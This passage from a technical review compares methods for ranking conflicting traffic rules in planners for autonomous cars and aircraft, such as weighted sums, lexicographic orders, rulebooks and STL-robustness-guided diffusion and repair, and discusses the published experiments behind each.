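These results are at best indirect evidence for STL. They show that a tree search over 20-second manoeuvres, with a learned prior and a separate term for the recommended route, can land a realistically simulated aircraft alongside human pilots without alarming them. This removes some doubt about the parts that the STL planner shares, such as the coarse manoeuvres. But the study uses no STL formula, so it can't show whether robustness would guide the search as well as a reference path does. Navarro and colleagues mention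 STL specifications only as another possible source for the reference term.

The two heuristics would probably perform differently. A reference path gives the search a signal everywhere, because every manoeuvre moves the aircraft closer to the path or further from it, whereas the landing formula's robustness has flat stretches. A formula permits any route through the regions, which leaves an aircraft more room to give way. It is also easier to adapt to a new rule, since a library of reference paths needs flights that already follow that rule. Repeating the study with robustness in place of P_R would test these expectations.

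In 2022, Aloor and colleagues named tests in a high-fidelity simulator and on real flights as future work. SoRTS was tested in such a simulator, but with a different kind of guidance. None of the works discussed here reports either kind of test for a planner whose search is guided by an STL formula.

### Learning safety rules from incident reports

In these experiments, people supplied the rule, either as a formula or by choosing reference flights. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) instead learns safety rules from data, and cites *Follow The Rules* as a method that assumes its rules are given. The learned rules concern runway incursions, where an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway that another aircraft needs, so they apply on the ground, not in the traffic pattern.

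The method compares reports of incidents with recordings of normal operations. A language model extracts simple facts from each report, such as "aircraft A is landing on runway 1" or "aircraft B is crossing runway 1". A second model, which can process images, does the same for maps of routine traffic. A logic program then searches for rules that cover the incidents and none of the routine scenes.

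Because the extracted facts contain errors, Wang and colleagues check them repeatedly. They first pair each report with one routine scene and discard the pair if no rule can separate the two. They then add the remaining pairs one at a time, keeping each only if some set of rules fits both it and everything already accepted. If none does, they try removing individual examples from the new pair. Finally, they delete any rule that covers less than a fifth as many incidents as the rule that covers the most.

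The method produced 15 rules from 300 reports. One flags a collision risk if an aircraft crosses a runway where another is landing. The test set had 38 scenarios, 28 from real incidents and 10 that the researchers constructed. It included 44 examples of incursions and 44 of safe situations. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of incursions that the rules detect).

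| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| World2Rules | 94.0% |
| Language model (GPT-4o) writes the rules directly | 70.4% |
| Logic program without the repeated checks | 50.8% |

The learned rules detected 39 of the 44 incursions and raised no false alarms. With 10 reports instead of 300, they detected 16. The abstract's improvements of 23.6% and 43.2% are differences in percentage points. Zero false alarms in 44 safe examples is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

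To check that their vocabulary of 13 predicates could express every scenario, Wang and colleagues wrote a set of rules by hand, and these rules classified the whole test set correctly. They reasonably don't treat them as a competitor to the learned rules, since they wrote them to fit those scenarios. Still, the experiment doesn't show that learning produces better rules than an expert would. Learning may be more useful for finding omissions, for example when an incident report describes a danger that no existing rule covers.

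No planner has yet used these rules in the experiments that Wang and colleagues report, and two obstacles stand between them and a robustness-guided search. The rules describe a single moment, so they can't express a condition such as "wait until the landing aircraft has left the runway". Wang and colleagues list reasoning about time as future work. An engineer could put a simple rule into STL by requiring that the forbidden situation never occur:

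□ ¬(A is crossing the runway ∧ B is landing on it)

The other obstacle is that the facts in these rules can only be true or false. To compute a robustness value, the engineer would have to replace each with a measurable quantity, such as A's distance from the edge of the runway and B's distance from the touchdown point.

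## Rules that conflict and how to rank them

Suppose a broken-down vehicle blocks a car's lane, and the car can pass it only by entering the next lane. If the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane, no trajectory satisfies all three, so their conjunction always has negative robustness. The search has to return a trajectory that breaks at least one rule, and the minimum of the three margins, all in metres here, is a poor guide to which one.

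| Manoeuvre | Clearance | Progress | Lane | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the vehicle | 5 | −20 | 0.5 | −20 |
| Pass in the next lane | 1 | 10 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | −0.3 | 10 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The last manoeuvre scrapes along the vehicle, overlapping it by 30 cm. It still has the highest robustness because its violation is the smallest in metres.

### Weighted sums

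The simplest way to rank rules in the search is to give each one a weight. Halder and colleagues first turn robustness into a penalty by keeping only its negative part. The penalty is 0 for a rule the trajectory follows and the size of the violation for a rule it breaks, so following one rule by a wide margin can't offset breaking another. A weighted sum multiplies each penalty by its rule's weight and adds the results. With a weight of 10 for collisions and 1 for the other rules, the total is 20 for stopping, 1.5 for passing and 3 for squeezing past, so the car passes.

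Now suppose oncoming traffic fills the next lane, so the planner can only stop (20) or squeeze past (3). Squeezing past has the lower weighted sum, so the planner accepts a collision to save 20 metres of progress. A collision weight above 67 would prevent this, but if stopping lost 60 metres instead of 20, the weight would have to exceed 200. Halder and colleagues object to weights because the right values depend heavily on the scene and engineers easily misinterpret them.

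A weighted sum can also exclude compromises. Suppose three trajectories have penalties of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) under two rules. With equal weights of 1, the totals are 10, 10 and 12. Unequal weights favor one of the extremes even more, so the compromise never has the lowest total, although an engineer might well prefer it.

### Lexicographic orders

In a lexicographic order, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions ranks first, progress second and lane-keeping third, a car blocked by an obstacle passes it when the next lane is free and otherwise stops, however much progress it loses.

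The drawback is that real-valued costs hardly ever tie exactly. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one trajectory violates the top rule by 3.005 and the second rule by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. The strict order prefers the first trajectory because it violates the top rule by 0.001 less, despite its much larger violation of the second rule.

Treating nearly equal costs as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose differences below 0.01 count as ties, and trajectories A, B and C have costs of 3.000, 3.008 and 3.016 under the top rule and 3, 2 and 1 under the second. B beats A and C beats B on the second rule, but A beats C on the top rule, so no trajectory is best. A fixed threshold avoids this because all costs on its acceptable side count as equal.

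Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, use such thresholds in Monte Carlo tree search for a car merging into traffic. Their search computes a separate selection score for each priority level and compares actions level by level. If two actions both score above a level's threshold, the search compares them on the next level.

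They relax the order because their search samples only some of the possible futures. Under a strict order, a single simulated collision would make the search abandon a branch for one that is worse on every other criterion. If 1 of 100 simulations ends in a collision with a reward of −1, the average is −0.01. With a threshold of −0.05, the search would ignore that difference and compare the branches on the lower levels. It would also ignore a real collision risk of up to 5%, so choosing the threshold is a safety decision. The rewards are fixed penalties for breaking formulas in linear temporal logic, but an engineer could replace them with costs computed from robustness.

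### Rulebooks

A lexicographic order has to rank every pair of rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) defines a rulebook, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, as a set of rules with a priority relation that may leave some pairs unranked. Each rule is a function that assigns an outcome a violation score of zero or more, so the cost derived from robustness can serve as a rule.

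Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle and has four options:

- a stops at the obstacle.
- b stays in its lane but passes too close.
- c crosses the lane boundary and keeps enough clearance.
- d does the same as c on a longer path.

Getting past the obstacle has the highest priority and a short path the lowest. Clearance and lane-keeping are in between, with no ranking between them. The rulebook therefore ranks trajectories b, c and d above a, and c above d, but doesn't rank b against c or d. If an engineer gives lane-keeping priority over clearance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If clearance has priority over lane-keeping, the order is c, d, b, a.

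Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority in this way never reverses a strict preference the rulebook already had. Neither does adding a new rule below all the others, or merging rules of equal rank into one, for example by a weighted sum. A national authority could therefore publish a short rulebook, and a manufacturer could complete it without contradicting it. If every pair of rules is ranked, the result is the lexicographic order.

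### A reward that preserves the ranking

Most tree searches compare branches by a single number. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, construct such a number for a fully ranked list of N rules. They rank trajectories by which rules they satisfy. With three rules, a trajectory that satisfies all of them has rank 1, one that satisfies only the first has rank 4, one that satisfies only the second and third has rank 5, and one that satisfies none has rank 8. The reward is the sum over all rules of

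a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N

Here ρᵢ is the robustness of rule i, and rule 1 is the most important. The step function is 0 if ρᵢ is negative and 1 otherwise. The constant a is slightly above 2, and the program scales every robustness value to between −a/2 and a/2.

With a = 2.01, the value they use, satisfying the three rules earns bonuses of 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. A trajectory that satisfies only the first rule gets 8.12, which is 2.07 more than the 6.05 for one that satisfies only the other two. The rest of the reward is the average robustness, which can differ by at most 2.01 between two trajectories, so it can't reverse the order and only separates trajectories of the same rank. This works for any number of rules, because each bonus exceeds the sum of all lower bonuses by more than a.

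This reward avoids the problem of the 0.001 difference except when robustness is near zero, where a tiny change can gain or lose the trajectory the whole bonus. But it largely ignores the size of violations. Suppose a collision is unavoidable, and the car can either leave its lane and hit the obstacle gently or stay in its lane and hit it hard. Neither option earns the collision bonus, but staying in the lane earns the lane-keeping bonus. The average robustness is higher for the gentle impact, but with three rules the difference is usually too small to outweigh a bonus of 2.01.

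Veer and colleagues also replace the step with a steep sigmoid of c·ρᵢ for gradient-based optimisation. Their proof doesn't cover this smooth version, which can rank trajectories in the wrong order when ρᵢ is near zero. With c = 30, the value they use to plot the function, a trajectory that satisfies the top rule by only 0.01 gets 57% of the bonus, or 4.66. If it clearly breaks the other two rules, it ranks below a trajectory that clearly breaks the top rule and comfortably satisfies the others. Tree search doesn't need gradients, so it can use the exact step.

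The planner first builds a tree of 7,776 trajectories by trying six combinations of acceleration and steering at each of five steps. It scores them all on a graphics processor in under 0.04 seconds and picks the best. It then refines that trajectory with ten steps of gradient-based optimisation.

They tested it in simulation on a road where a stationary vehicle stood ahead. The rules, in order of importance, were to avoid collisions, not to cross the solid line to the shoulder, not to cross the dashed line to the next lane, to finish aligned with the lane, to drive at 2 m/s or more, and to stay at or below 15 m/s. With the same settings throughout, the planner did the following:

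- When the car was too fast to stop and the next lane had a gap, it changed lanes.
- When the car was too fast to stop and there was no gap, it passed on the shoulder.
- When the car was slow enough to stop, it stopped and broke the minimum-speed rule.
- When the stationary vehicle left enough room within the lane, it drove past and kept every rule.

Planning took at most 0.097 seconds in these scenes and 0.133 seconds in two intersection scenes. Six scenes are too few to measure reliability, and the planner knew in advance how the other vehicles would move. The scene in which the car stops also shows how much its behavior depends on the order of the rules. Under this order, crossing the dashed line is worse than standing still, so the car would wait indefinitely behind a broken-down vehicle even if the next lane were empty.

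### Joining the size and duration of a violation

Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane-keeping, so their car passes. They also want it to return to its lane afterwards, which standard robustness doesn't reward. Their measure therefore gives each predicate, at each time step k, a value that combines distance and duration. Its size is the largest value of

w · τ/K + |margin at step k + τ|

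where τ counts steps ahead for as long as the margin keeps its sign, K is the number of steps in the plan and w is a weight. The value has the sign of the current margin. The rest of the formula uses the ordinary minimum and maximum, so the sign remains correct.

In their driving tests, w and K are both 15, so each further step outside the lane counts as much as an extra metre. Suppose a car leaves its lane at step 5 and has margins of −0.5, −1, −1 and −0.5 metres before it returns. The value at step 5 is −3.5, the negative of the largest of 0.5, 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0.5. If the car instead stays a metre outside until step 15, the value is −11. Ordinary robustness is −1 in both cases.

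Choosing w again means comparing unlike quantities. A step lasts 0.2 seconds, so w = 15 makes 0.2 seconds equivalent to a metre for a distance rule and to 1 m/s for a speed rule. Halder and colleagues consider w easy to tune because the engineer only has to look at the range of one predicate at a time, but they used the same value for every predicate.

### Cost levels and a single integer

Next, Halder and colleagues sort each rule's cost into levels. Level 0 means no violation, and higher levels cover successive intervals of cost, the last with no upper limit. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might fall into the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a much higher one. Differences within a level are ignored, so lower-priority rules can determine the choice.

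The levels also make it possible to pack all the costs into one integer. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the highest levels are 1 for collisions, 6 for progress and 3 for lane-keeping. In binary notation, these need one, three and two digits, or bits. The program writes the levels next to each other, with the most important rule first. This amounts to

score = 32 · collision level + 4 · progress level + lane level

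and the lowest score is best.

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Passes, similar progress, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Passes, most progress, doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

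The score is a weighted sum, but no gain in progress can offset a collision. At their worst levels, progress and lane-keeping together add 4 · 6 + 3 = 27 to the score, less than the 32 that a collision adds. Weights can guarantee this order because the levels are whole numbers with a known maximum. If the levels could be any real numbers, a single score generally couldn't represent a lexicographic order.

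### Where the levels reverse an order

Discretisation can reverse the exact order when two trajectories fall into the same level of the rule that separates them. In the table, the third trajectory makes more progress than the second, so the exact lexicographic order ranks it higher. But Halder and colleagues put progress costs from 5 to 7 into one level, so the two trajectories tie on progress, and the second ranks higher because it does better on lane-keeping.

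Whether this is an error depends on what the engineer wants. If a slightly longer shortfall in progress is unimportant, the levels match the intended priorities better than the exact order does. Discretisation makes it rarer for a difference of 0.001 to decide the comparison, but this can still happen when the two values fall on either side of a boundary between levels. With a boundary at 7, for example, 6.9995 and 7.0005 fall into different levels, so the lower-ranked rules no longer affect the result.

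Halder and colleagues measured the effect in a simple system with one position variable and eight ranked rules, for which they could compute the exact optimum. In one case with five intervals per rule, the discretised solution violated the second rule more than necessary in order to satisfy the third, which the exact solution could not satisfy. Across 10,000 random cases, the average excess violation fell as the number of intervals grew. In the case they examined in detail, giving more intervals to the higher-priority rules worked better when there were fewer than 40 in total, and spreading them evenly worked better with 40 or more.

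### The path-integral solver and the driving tests

The integer score jumps from one value to another, so gradients are useless. Halder and colleagues minimise it with model predictive path integral control, a method that searches by random sampling. It starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and improves it in rounds:

1. The solver adds random noise to the commands many times and clips the results to what the vehicle can do.
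2. It simulates each command sequence and computes the score of the resulting trajectory.
3. It gives each sample a weight that falls exponentially with the score, and moves the commands towards the weighted average.
4. It reduces the noise and begins the next round.

Earlier versions of the solver always added a penalty for large commands, which would interfere with the ranking. Its size depends on the ratio between the temperature and the variance of the noise, where a lower temperature makes the weighting sharper. Halder and colleagues lower the temperature faster than the variance, so the penalty shrinks to zero. They also keep the noise high for longer, use fewer samples in later rounds and return the best trajectory from any round. On the simple system, these changes reduced the average gap to the optimal score from 4.13% to 0.26%.

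The driving tests used 12 rules and scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations. The rules on vehicle limits and collisions had one violation level each, and the other ten rules had 31 each. The score therefore needs 2 + 10 · 5 = 52 bits, which fits in a 64-bit integer. Each plan covered 3 seconds and used about 11,000 sampled trajectories.

In one scenario, the car had to turn left at a busy intersection while an ambulance approached from behind and another driver cut in. Using the combined measure, the car moved aside for the ambulance, returned to its lane, and braked hard for the other driver. When the researchers repeated the test with a form of time robustness, the car drove off the road and did not return. For the lane rule, the combined measure took about twice as long to compute as ordinary robustness, but total solve time rose only from 355 to 377 milliseconds.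 In a separate comparison of 21 trajectories past the broken-down vehicle, the power mean and a measure of duration and severity also separated the manoeuvres well.

Halder and colleagues then compared the single score with the usual way of solving a lexicographic problem, which optimises one rule at a time and holds the earlier results fixed. On 1,750 scenarios, planning with the single score took 0.38 seconds per plan on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule method. The rule-by-rule method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of scenarios, and in the rest the two methods produced nearly identical solutions. The failure rate partly reflects the implementation, which discarded every sample that violated the earlier results, so a different solver might fail less often.

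The comparison with other solvers is less one-sided. The path-integral solver did at least as well as random sampling in 93.1% of scenarios and at least as well as differential evolution, a standard optimisation method, in 75.0%. These percentages include ties, so differential evolution found a strictly better plan in the remaining 25% of scenarios.

A solve time of 0.38 seconds is also longer than the 0.2 seconds for which the simulated car follows each plan before starting the next. The simulation can pause while the solver works, but on a road, the solver would have to be about twice as fast, or the car would have to follow each plan for longer. Halder and colleagues list real-world tests as future work.

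The range of costs that each rule's levels cover was still chosen by hand, because the rules use different units. Choosing these ranges is easier than choosing weights, since changing one rule's levels doesn't affect its priority over the others.

### Ranking under uncertainty

These methods assume that each trajectory has a known outcome. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks to the case where other road users may react in several ways, without changing the rules' priorities. Each trajectory then has a probability distribution of violations for each rule. For each rule, the engineer chooses a threshold and a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case. The rule's violation is then the amount by which the risk exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't.

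In the example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows, because they think it is giving way. The collision rule measures the square of the impact speed and ranks above lane-keeping. Traffic flow and comfort come last and are not ranked against each other.

| Trajectory | Collision probability | Average violation | Worst case | Other rules it breaks |
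|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed and swerve by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 | Lane-keeping |

Any of the four manoeuvres can rank first under the same rulebook, depending on the limits the engineer sets. If the engineer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, the car keeps its speed, because this breaks no other rule. If the engineer accepts no collision risk, the car brakes hard, or swerves if the lane rule allows a metre of deviation. If the engineer instead limits the worst case to 200 and doesn't allow the swerve, the car slows gently, although this makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping its speed.

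Like the cost levels, the thresholds let lower rules decide once the top rule's risk is acceptable. Above the threshold, the rulebook still compares risks exactly, so a difference of 0.001 can override the lower rules. If several trajectories fall below all the thresholds, the rulebook treats them as equally good, and the planner needs another way to choose among them.

Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences can't form a cycle. Finding the best trajectory among all possible ones is harder, because existing rulebook algorithms need average risks and violations that add up along the path, while robustness takes a minimum or maximum. This restriction doesn't apply to comparing a short list of candidates from several planners, including learned ones, and Wongpiromsarn expects the method to be particularly useful there.

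### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national and global regulations after an informed public debate, not by engineers. They would let manufacturers settle the rest.

In one of their own tests, the researchers gave a planner false information that two vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. With a single collision rule, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. Passengers, insurers and the people in the other vehicles might judge that choice differently.

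A public order of priorities would still leave much of the car's behaviour undecided. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the rulebook stays fixed while the risk measure and thresholds determine what the car does. A regulator who wants to control the behaviour would have to set those too, at least for collisions. Halder and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for individual cases. Their planner is used only when ordinary planning finds no trajectory that keeps every rule, and they recommend that a human operator or an automated system approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

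There are also reasons to leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Ranking every pair would force decisions that nobody has good grounds for. Wongpiromsarn suggests that the safety of property and the safety of animals may not be comparable, and cites preference data in which people disagree about the best way to drive. Leaving such pairs unranked makes the disagreement explicit and allows for local custom.

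The rulebook may not identify a single best trajectory, because it can leave two trajectories unranked. A single score can't represent this, since it always ranks two trajectories or declares them equal. The planner could keep every candidate that no other candidate beats under the rules, then choose the one with the highest prior from the learned planner. Human habits learned from demonstrations would then affect the choice only where the rules leave it open, which seems a reasonable use of the learned model.

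### Priorities in a single weighted term

Aloor and colleagues add only one rule term, c₂ · H(s,a), to their selection score. Raising c₂ gives the rules more weight relative to the prior and the traffic map, but it doesn't change how the rules compare with each other. The search needs changes in three places to respect a priority order.

The number used to compute H has to reflect the priority order of the rules. The engineer could use the negative of Halder and colleagues' integer, so that −5 scores higher than −48, or Veer and colleagues' reward with the exact step function. If the smallest difference between two scores is 1, the engineer can also choose c₂ without knowing the units. A c₂ above about 7.1, the limit calculated earlier for the other two terms in 50 simulations, lets even the lowest-priority rule outweigh those terms.

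H also can no longer be a plain average. Suppose a manoeuvre scores 5 in nine simulations and 48, a collision, in the tenth. Its average is 9.3, which is better than the 20 for staying behind the broken-down vehicle. Averaging turns the strict order back into a weighted sum, so progress can outweigh a 10% risk of collision. Passing the best score up the tree solves this if the collision results only from the planner's own later choices, but it hides the danger if the collision depends on another driver. In that case, the search needs a separate risk estimate for each priority level, compared level by level with thresholds, instead of a single term.

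The planner has to fly the manoeuvre with the best score. If it picks at random instead, it can still choose one that the search ranked last for breaking the highest-priority rule.

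## Tests in road traffic

Planners similar to the aircraft planner have been tested in simulated road traffic, where robustness also guides a learned model while it plans. The tests differ in how realistically the other vehicles behave. In an open-loop test, a program compares the car's plan with a recording of real traffic. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the start of its plan and then plans again from its new position. The other cars in a closed-loop test may still only replay a recording, so if the tested car brakes, a replayed car may drive into it from behind where a real driver would have slowed down.

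### Steering a diffusion model with robustness

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. In *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) trained such a model on nuScenes, a dataset with 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore. The network receives the local map and the recent movements of nearby cars. It produces accelerations and turning rates, which a simple vehicle model converts into a path the car can physically follow.

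The rule enters only when the model generates a trajectory. At each of the 100 steps, the program does the following:

1. The network predicts a slightly less noisy sequence of controls.
2. The program computes the robustness of the resulting path and its gradient, which shows how a small change in each control would alter the robustness.
3. It shifts the controls in the direction that raises the robustness, up to a fixed limit for that step.
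4. It adds a little random noise and passes the result to the next step.

The program generates several trajectories in this way, and the car follows the one that satisfies the rule best. The size and limit of the shifts determine how far the car can depart from recorded behaviour to satisfy the rule, as c₂ does in the tree search. In both methods, an engineer can change the formula without retraining the network.

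Zhong and colleagues tested five rules separately in 100 scenes of 20 seconds each. The same model drove every vehicle and replanned twice a second, so the vehicles could react to one another. The speed limit was the 75th percentile of the moving vehicles' speeds in the recorded scene, and each vehicle's target speed was half its recorded speed. The failure rate was the share of vehicles that collided or left the road.

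| Rule | Violation, unguided | Violation, guided | Failures, unguided | Failures, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below a speed limit | 1.380 | 0.019 | 30.1% | 16.5% |
| Drive at a target speed | 2.662 | 0.150 | 30.1% | 17.9% |
| Avoid collisions | 0.172 | 0.040 | 30.1% | 27.1% |
| Stay on the road | 0.369 | 0.341 | 30.1% | 45.5% |
| Reach a waypoint | 7.052 | 1.943 | 30.1% | 38.7% |

The violation scores have different units, so they can be compared only within a row. They are also separate from the robustness that guided the model. The speed-limit score, for example, adds up the excess speed over time, while exact robustness depends only on the worst moment. This separation makes the improvement more convincing than a rise in the guiding score would be.

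Guidance with the speed rule removed almost 99% of the speeding and nearly halved the failures, perhaps because slower traffic is easier to control. Guidance with the rule about staying on the road lowered that rule's violation score by only 8% and raised the failure rate by half. Failures include collisions, so guidance probably pushed vehicles away from the edge of the road and into each other. Guidance with the collision rule cut the collision score by three quarters but the failure rate by only three percentage points, so some vehicles probably left the road to avoid others.

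Optimising a formula's robustness therefore protects only the rules in that formula. The model also learns from the recordings to avoid collisions and stay on the road, but guidance weakens the effect of this training when it pulls the car away from recorded behaviour. A large c₂ carries the same risk in tree search. The remedy is to add the other important rules to the formula. When Zhong and colleagues combined the rules for staying on the road and stopping at stop signs, the stop-sign violation fell from 2.573 to 0.528 and the failure rate was 32.6%, much lower than with the road rule alone.

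The collision results also benefit from an advantage a real planner wouldn't have. The program guides all the vehicles together, so when two come too close, both trajectories change. An automated car can change only its own trajectory and has to predict whether the other driver will make room.

### Selecting trajectories and changing them

Zhong and colleagues also separated the effect of guidance from that of picking the best of several trajectories. The table shows the results for the speed limit.

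| Use of robustness | Violation | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.380 | 30.1% |
| Pick the best of several unguided trajectories | 1.327 | 29.4% |
| Guide a single trajectory | 0.039 | 22.3% |
| Guide several and pick the best | 0.019 | 16.5% |

Selecting the best sample hardly helped on its own, because a model that has learned to drive faster than the limit mostly produces samples that break the rule.

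Tree search could have the same problem, because it also selects from options instead of changing them. The aircraft planner is less at risk because its fixed library includes manoeuvres that pilots seldom fly. A road planner that built its tree entirely from a network's samples could search for a long time without finding a compliant branch.

When the program took five gradient steps at each stage of guidance instead of one, the speeding score fell slightly, from 0.0189 to 0.0156, but failures rose from 16.5% to 19.7%. Failures rose more when Zhong and colleagues used the same rule to optimise trajectories that SimNet, a behaviour-cloning model, had already produced. Speeding fell from 0.739 to 0.038, but failures rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. Alternating between the rule and the network seems to preserve more of what the network has learned about driving.

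### A faster method with adjustable rules

Meng and Fan developed a faster version of this approach in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). Their formula covers speed, distance to other vehicles, position in the lane and heading. For a lane change, it requires the car to reach the new lane eventually and then stay in it. The limits in the formula are inputs to the network, so an operator can change them without retraining.

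In a busy roundabout, a car with a maximum speed of 1 m/s waited until all the others had passed. With a maximum of 4 m/s, it joined the queue but gave way to fast vehicles, and with 6 m/s, it joined and kept its place.

Training has three stages. Since each recording shows only one way to handle a scene, an optimiser first generates up to 64 alternatives each for staying in the lane, changing left and changing right. A diffusion model then learns from these examples. Finally, a second network learns to correct trajectories that have negative robustness. At run time, the program guides only the last five denoising steps, which saves most of the computation.

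Before generating the alternatives, Meng and Fan set the limits for each recording so that the human trajectory had a robustness of zero. If a driver did 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the speed limit in the formula became 60. Every demonstration therefore complies with its formula. The model learns how driving varies with the limits, but not what the legal limits are, so the operator has to supply them at run time.

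In the open-loop test, the optimiser found at least one compliant trajectory in 96.1% of scenes, while a plain diffusion model trained on the same expanded data proposed one in 54.8%. In about four out of ten scenes, a compliant trajectory existed but selecting from the plain model's proposals could not have found it. Meng and Fan's full method raised the share to 84.0%.

The closed-loop test used 26 difficult scenes from nuScenes. Every half second, each method generated 64 trajectories, and the car took the first action of the trajectory with the highest robustness. TrafficSim, one of the comparison methods, includes the rule in its training loss.

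| Method | Compliant trajectories | Runs with a collision | Runs ending outside the lane | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 16.8% | 3 | 0 | 0.03 |
| TrafficSim | 31.1% | 7 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Zhong and colleagues' guidance | 70.4% | 3 | 0 | 9.28 |
| Meng and Fan, unguided | 44.8% | 5 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Meng and Fan, guided | 76.3% | 2 | 0 | 0.38 |

The compliance column covers all the trajectories that each model generated, including those the car never followed, so the differences on the road may have been smaller. If 16.8% of the plain model's trajectories comply, about 11 of every 64 do on average, and selection by robustness may often find one of them. This could explain why Zhong and colleagues' guidance quadrupled the compliant share without reducing the number of collisions.

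The best method had one fewer collision than plain diffusion, too small a difference to show that it is safer. Nine runs of the unguided version of Meng and Fan's method ended badly, compared with three for plain diffusion, although a larger share of its trajectories complied. With 26 runs, that difference could also be due to chance. The limits were the loosest values in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the methods would follow a strict speed limit. Meng and Fan do not state whether the other cars reacted.

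The new method's clearer advantage is speed. It took 0.38 seconds to make a decision that had to last half a second, while Zhong and colleagues' guidance took more than 9 seconds.

Putting the rule in the training loss led to higher compliance on a simpler task, in which a simulated pedestrian had to reach a goal without touching an oncoming robot. TrafficSim, which was trained this way, complied in 96.6% of cases and Meng and Fan's guided method in 92.1%, although TrafficSim's trajectories varied much less. Training may be enough for a short rule that never changes.

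### Repairing the plans of a complete driving system

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) repairs the planner's output without changing the planner. The program sits between the planning and control modules of Apollo, an open-source driving system. It predicts the relevant quantities along the planned trajectory, such as speed, distance to the stop line and the colour of the traffic light, and computes the robustness of Chinese traffic laws written in STL. If a violation seems likely, the program uses the gradient to find the quantity whose adjustment would help most and changes the plan. It later checks the control commands too, because some laws require actions that a trajectory doesn't contain, such as turning on fog lights and hazard lights in fog.

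Sun and colleagues state the aim as maximising

(robustness after repair − robustness before) / size of the change

Maximising the gain in robustness per unit of change favours small interventions, but taken literally it can favour repairs that are too small. Suppose a plan has a robustness of −4. A change of size 1 raises it to −1, a gain of 3 per unit, and a change of size 3 raises it to 2, a gain of 2 per unit. The smaller change is therefore preferred, although the repaired plan still breaks the law. The aim needs the added condition that the repaired plan complies whenever possible.

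Their red-light rule also raises a difficulty with facts that are not measurements. Part of the rule requires a car that is less than 2 metres from the stop line at a red light, and not turning right, to slow to below 0.5 m/s within three seconds. In their sample plan, after 8 seconds the light is red and the car is 0.75 metres past the line, moving at 3.89 m/s. The plan ends there, so the speed condition has a robustness of 0.5 − 3.89, or −3.39.

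The whole rule nevertheless has a robustness of 0 at that moment. In the published definition, the robustness of an equality such as "colour = red" is the negative of the absolute difference between its two sides, so it is never above 0. The "if" part joins this equality to the other conditions with "and", so its robustness can't exceed 0 either. The robustness of the implication is the larger of the "if" part's negated robustness, here 0, and −3.39. Running a red light can therefore never make the robustness negative. The program can still catch the violation if it intervenes at a threshold above 0, which also fits Sun and colleagues' aim of acting early.

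A threshold doesn't solve the problem with the colour codes. The sample plan codes yellow as 0, green as 1 and red as 2. If the program uses these numbers, yellow is further from red than green is, and so appears safer. An engineer could avoid this by treating the colour condition as true or false and computing robustness only for speed and distance.

Sun and colleagues tested the program with Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 on scenarios known to provoke violations of Chinese traffic law. They report significantly fewer violations, with negligible delay and few interventions. Because the scenarios provoke violations, the results don't show how often the program would help in ordinary traffic. The program treats the planner as a black box, so it could also repair a learned planner's plans.

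### Giving rules more weight in unfamiliar places

The constant c₂ gives the rule the same weight in every scene. *RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) describes such fixed influence as a weakness of earlier run-time methods, including the aircraft planner, which Patrikar and Scherer also worked on. The RuleFuser planner relies on learned behaviour in familiar scenes and on rules in unfamiliar ones.

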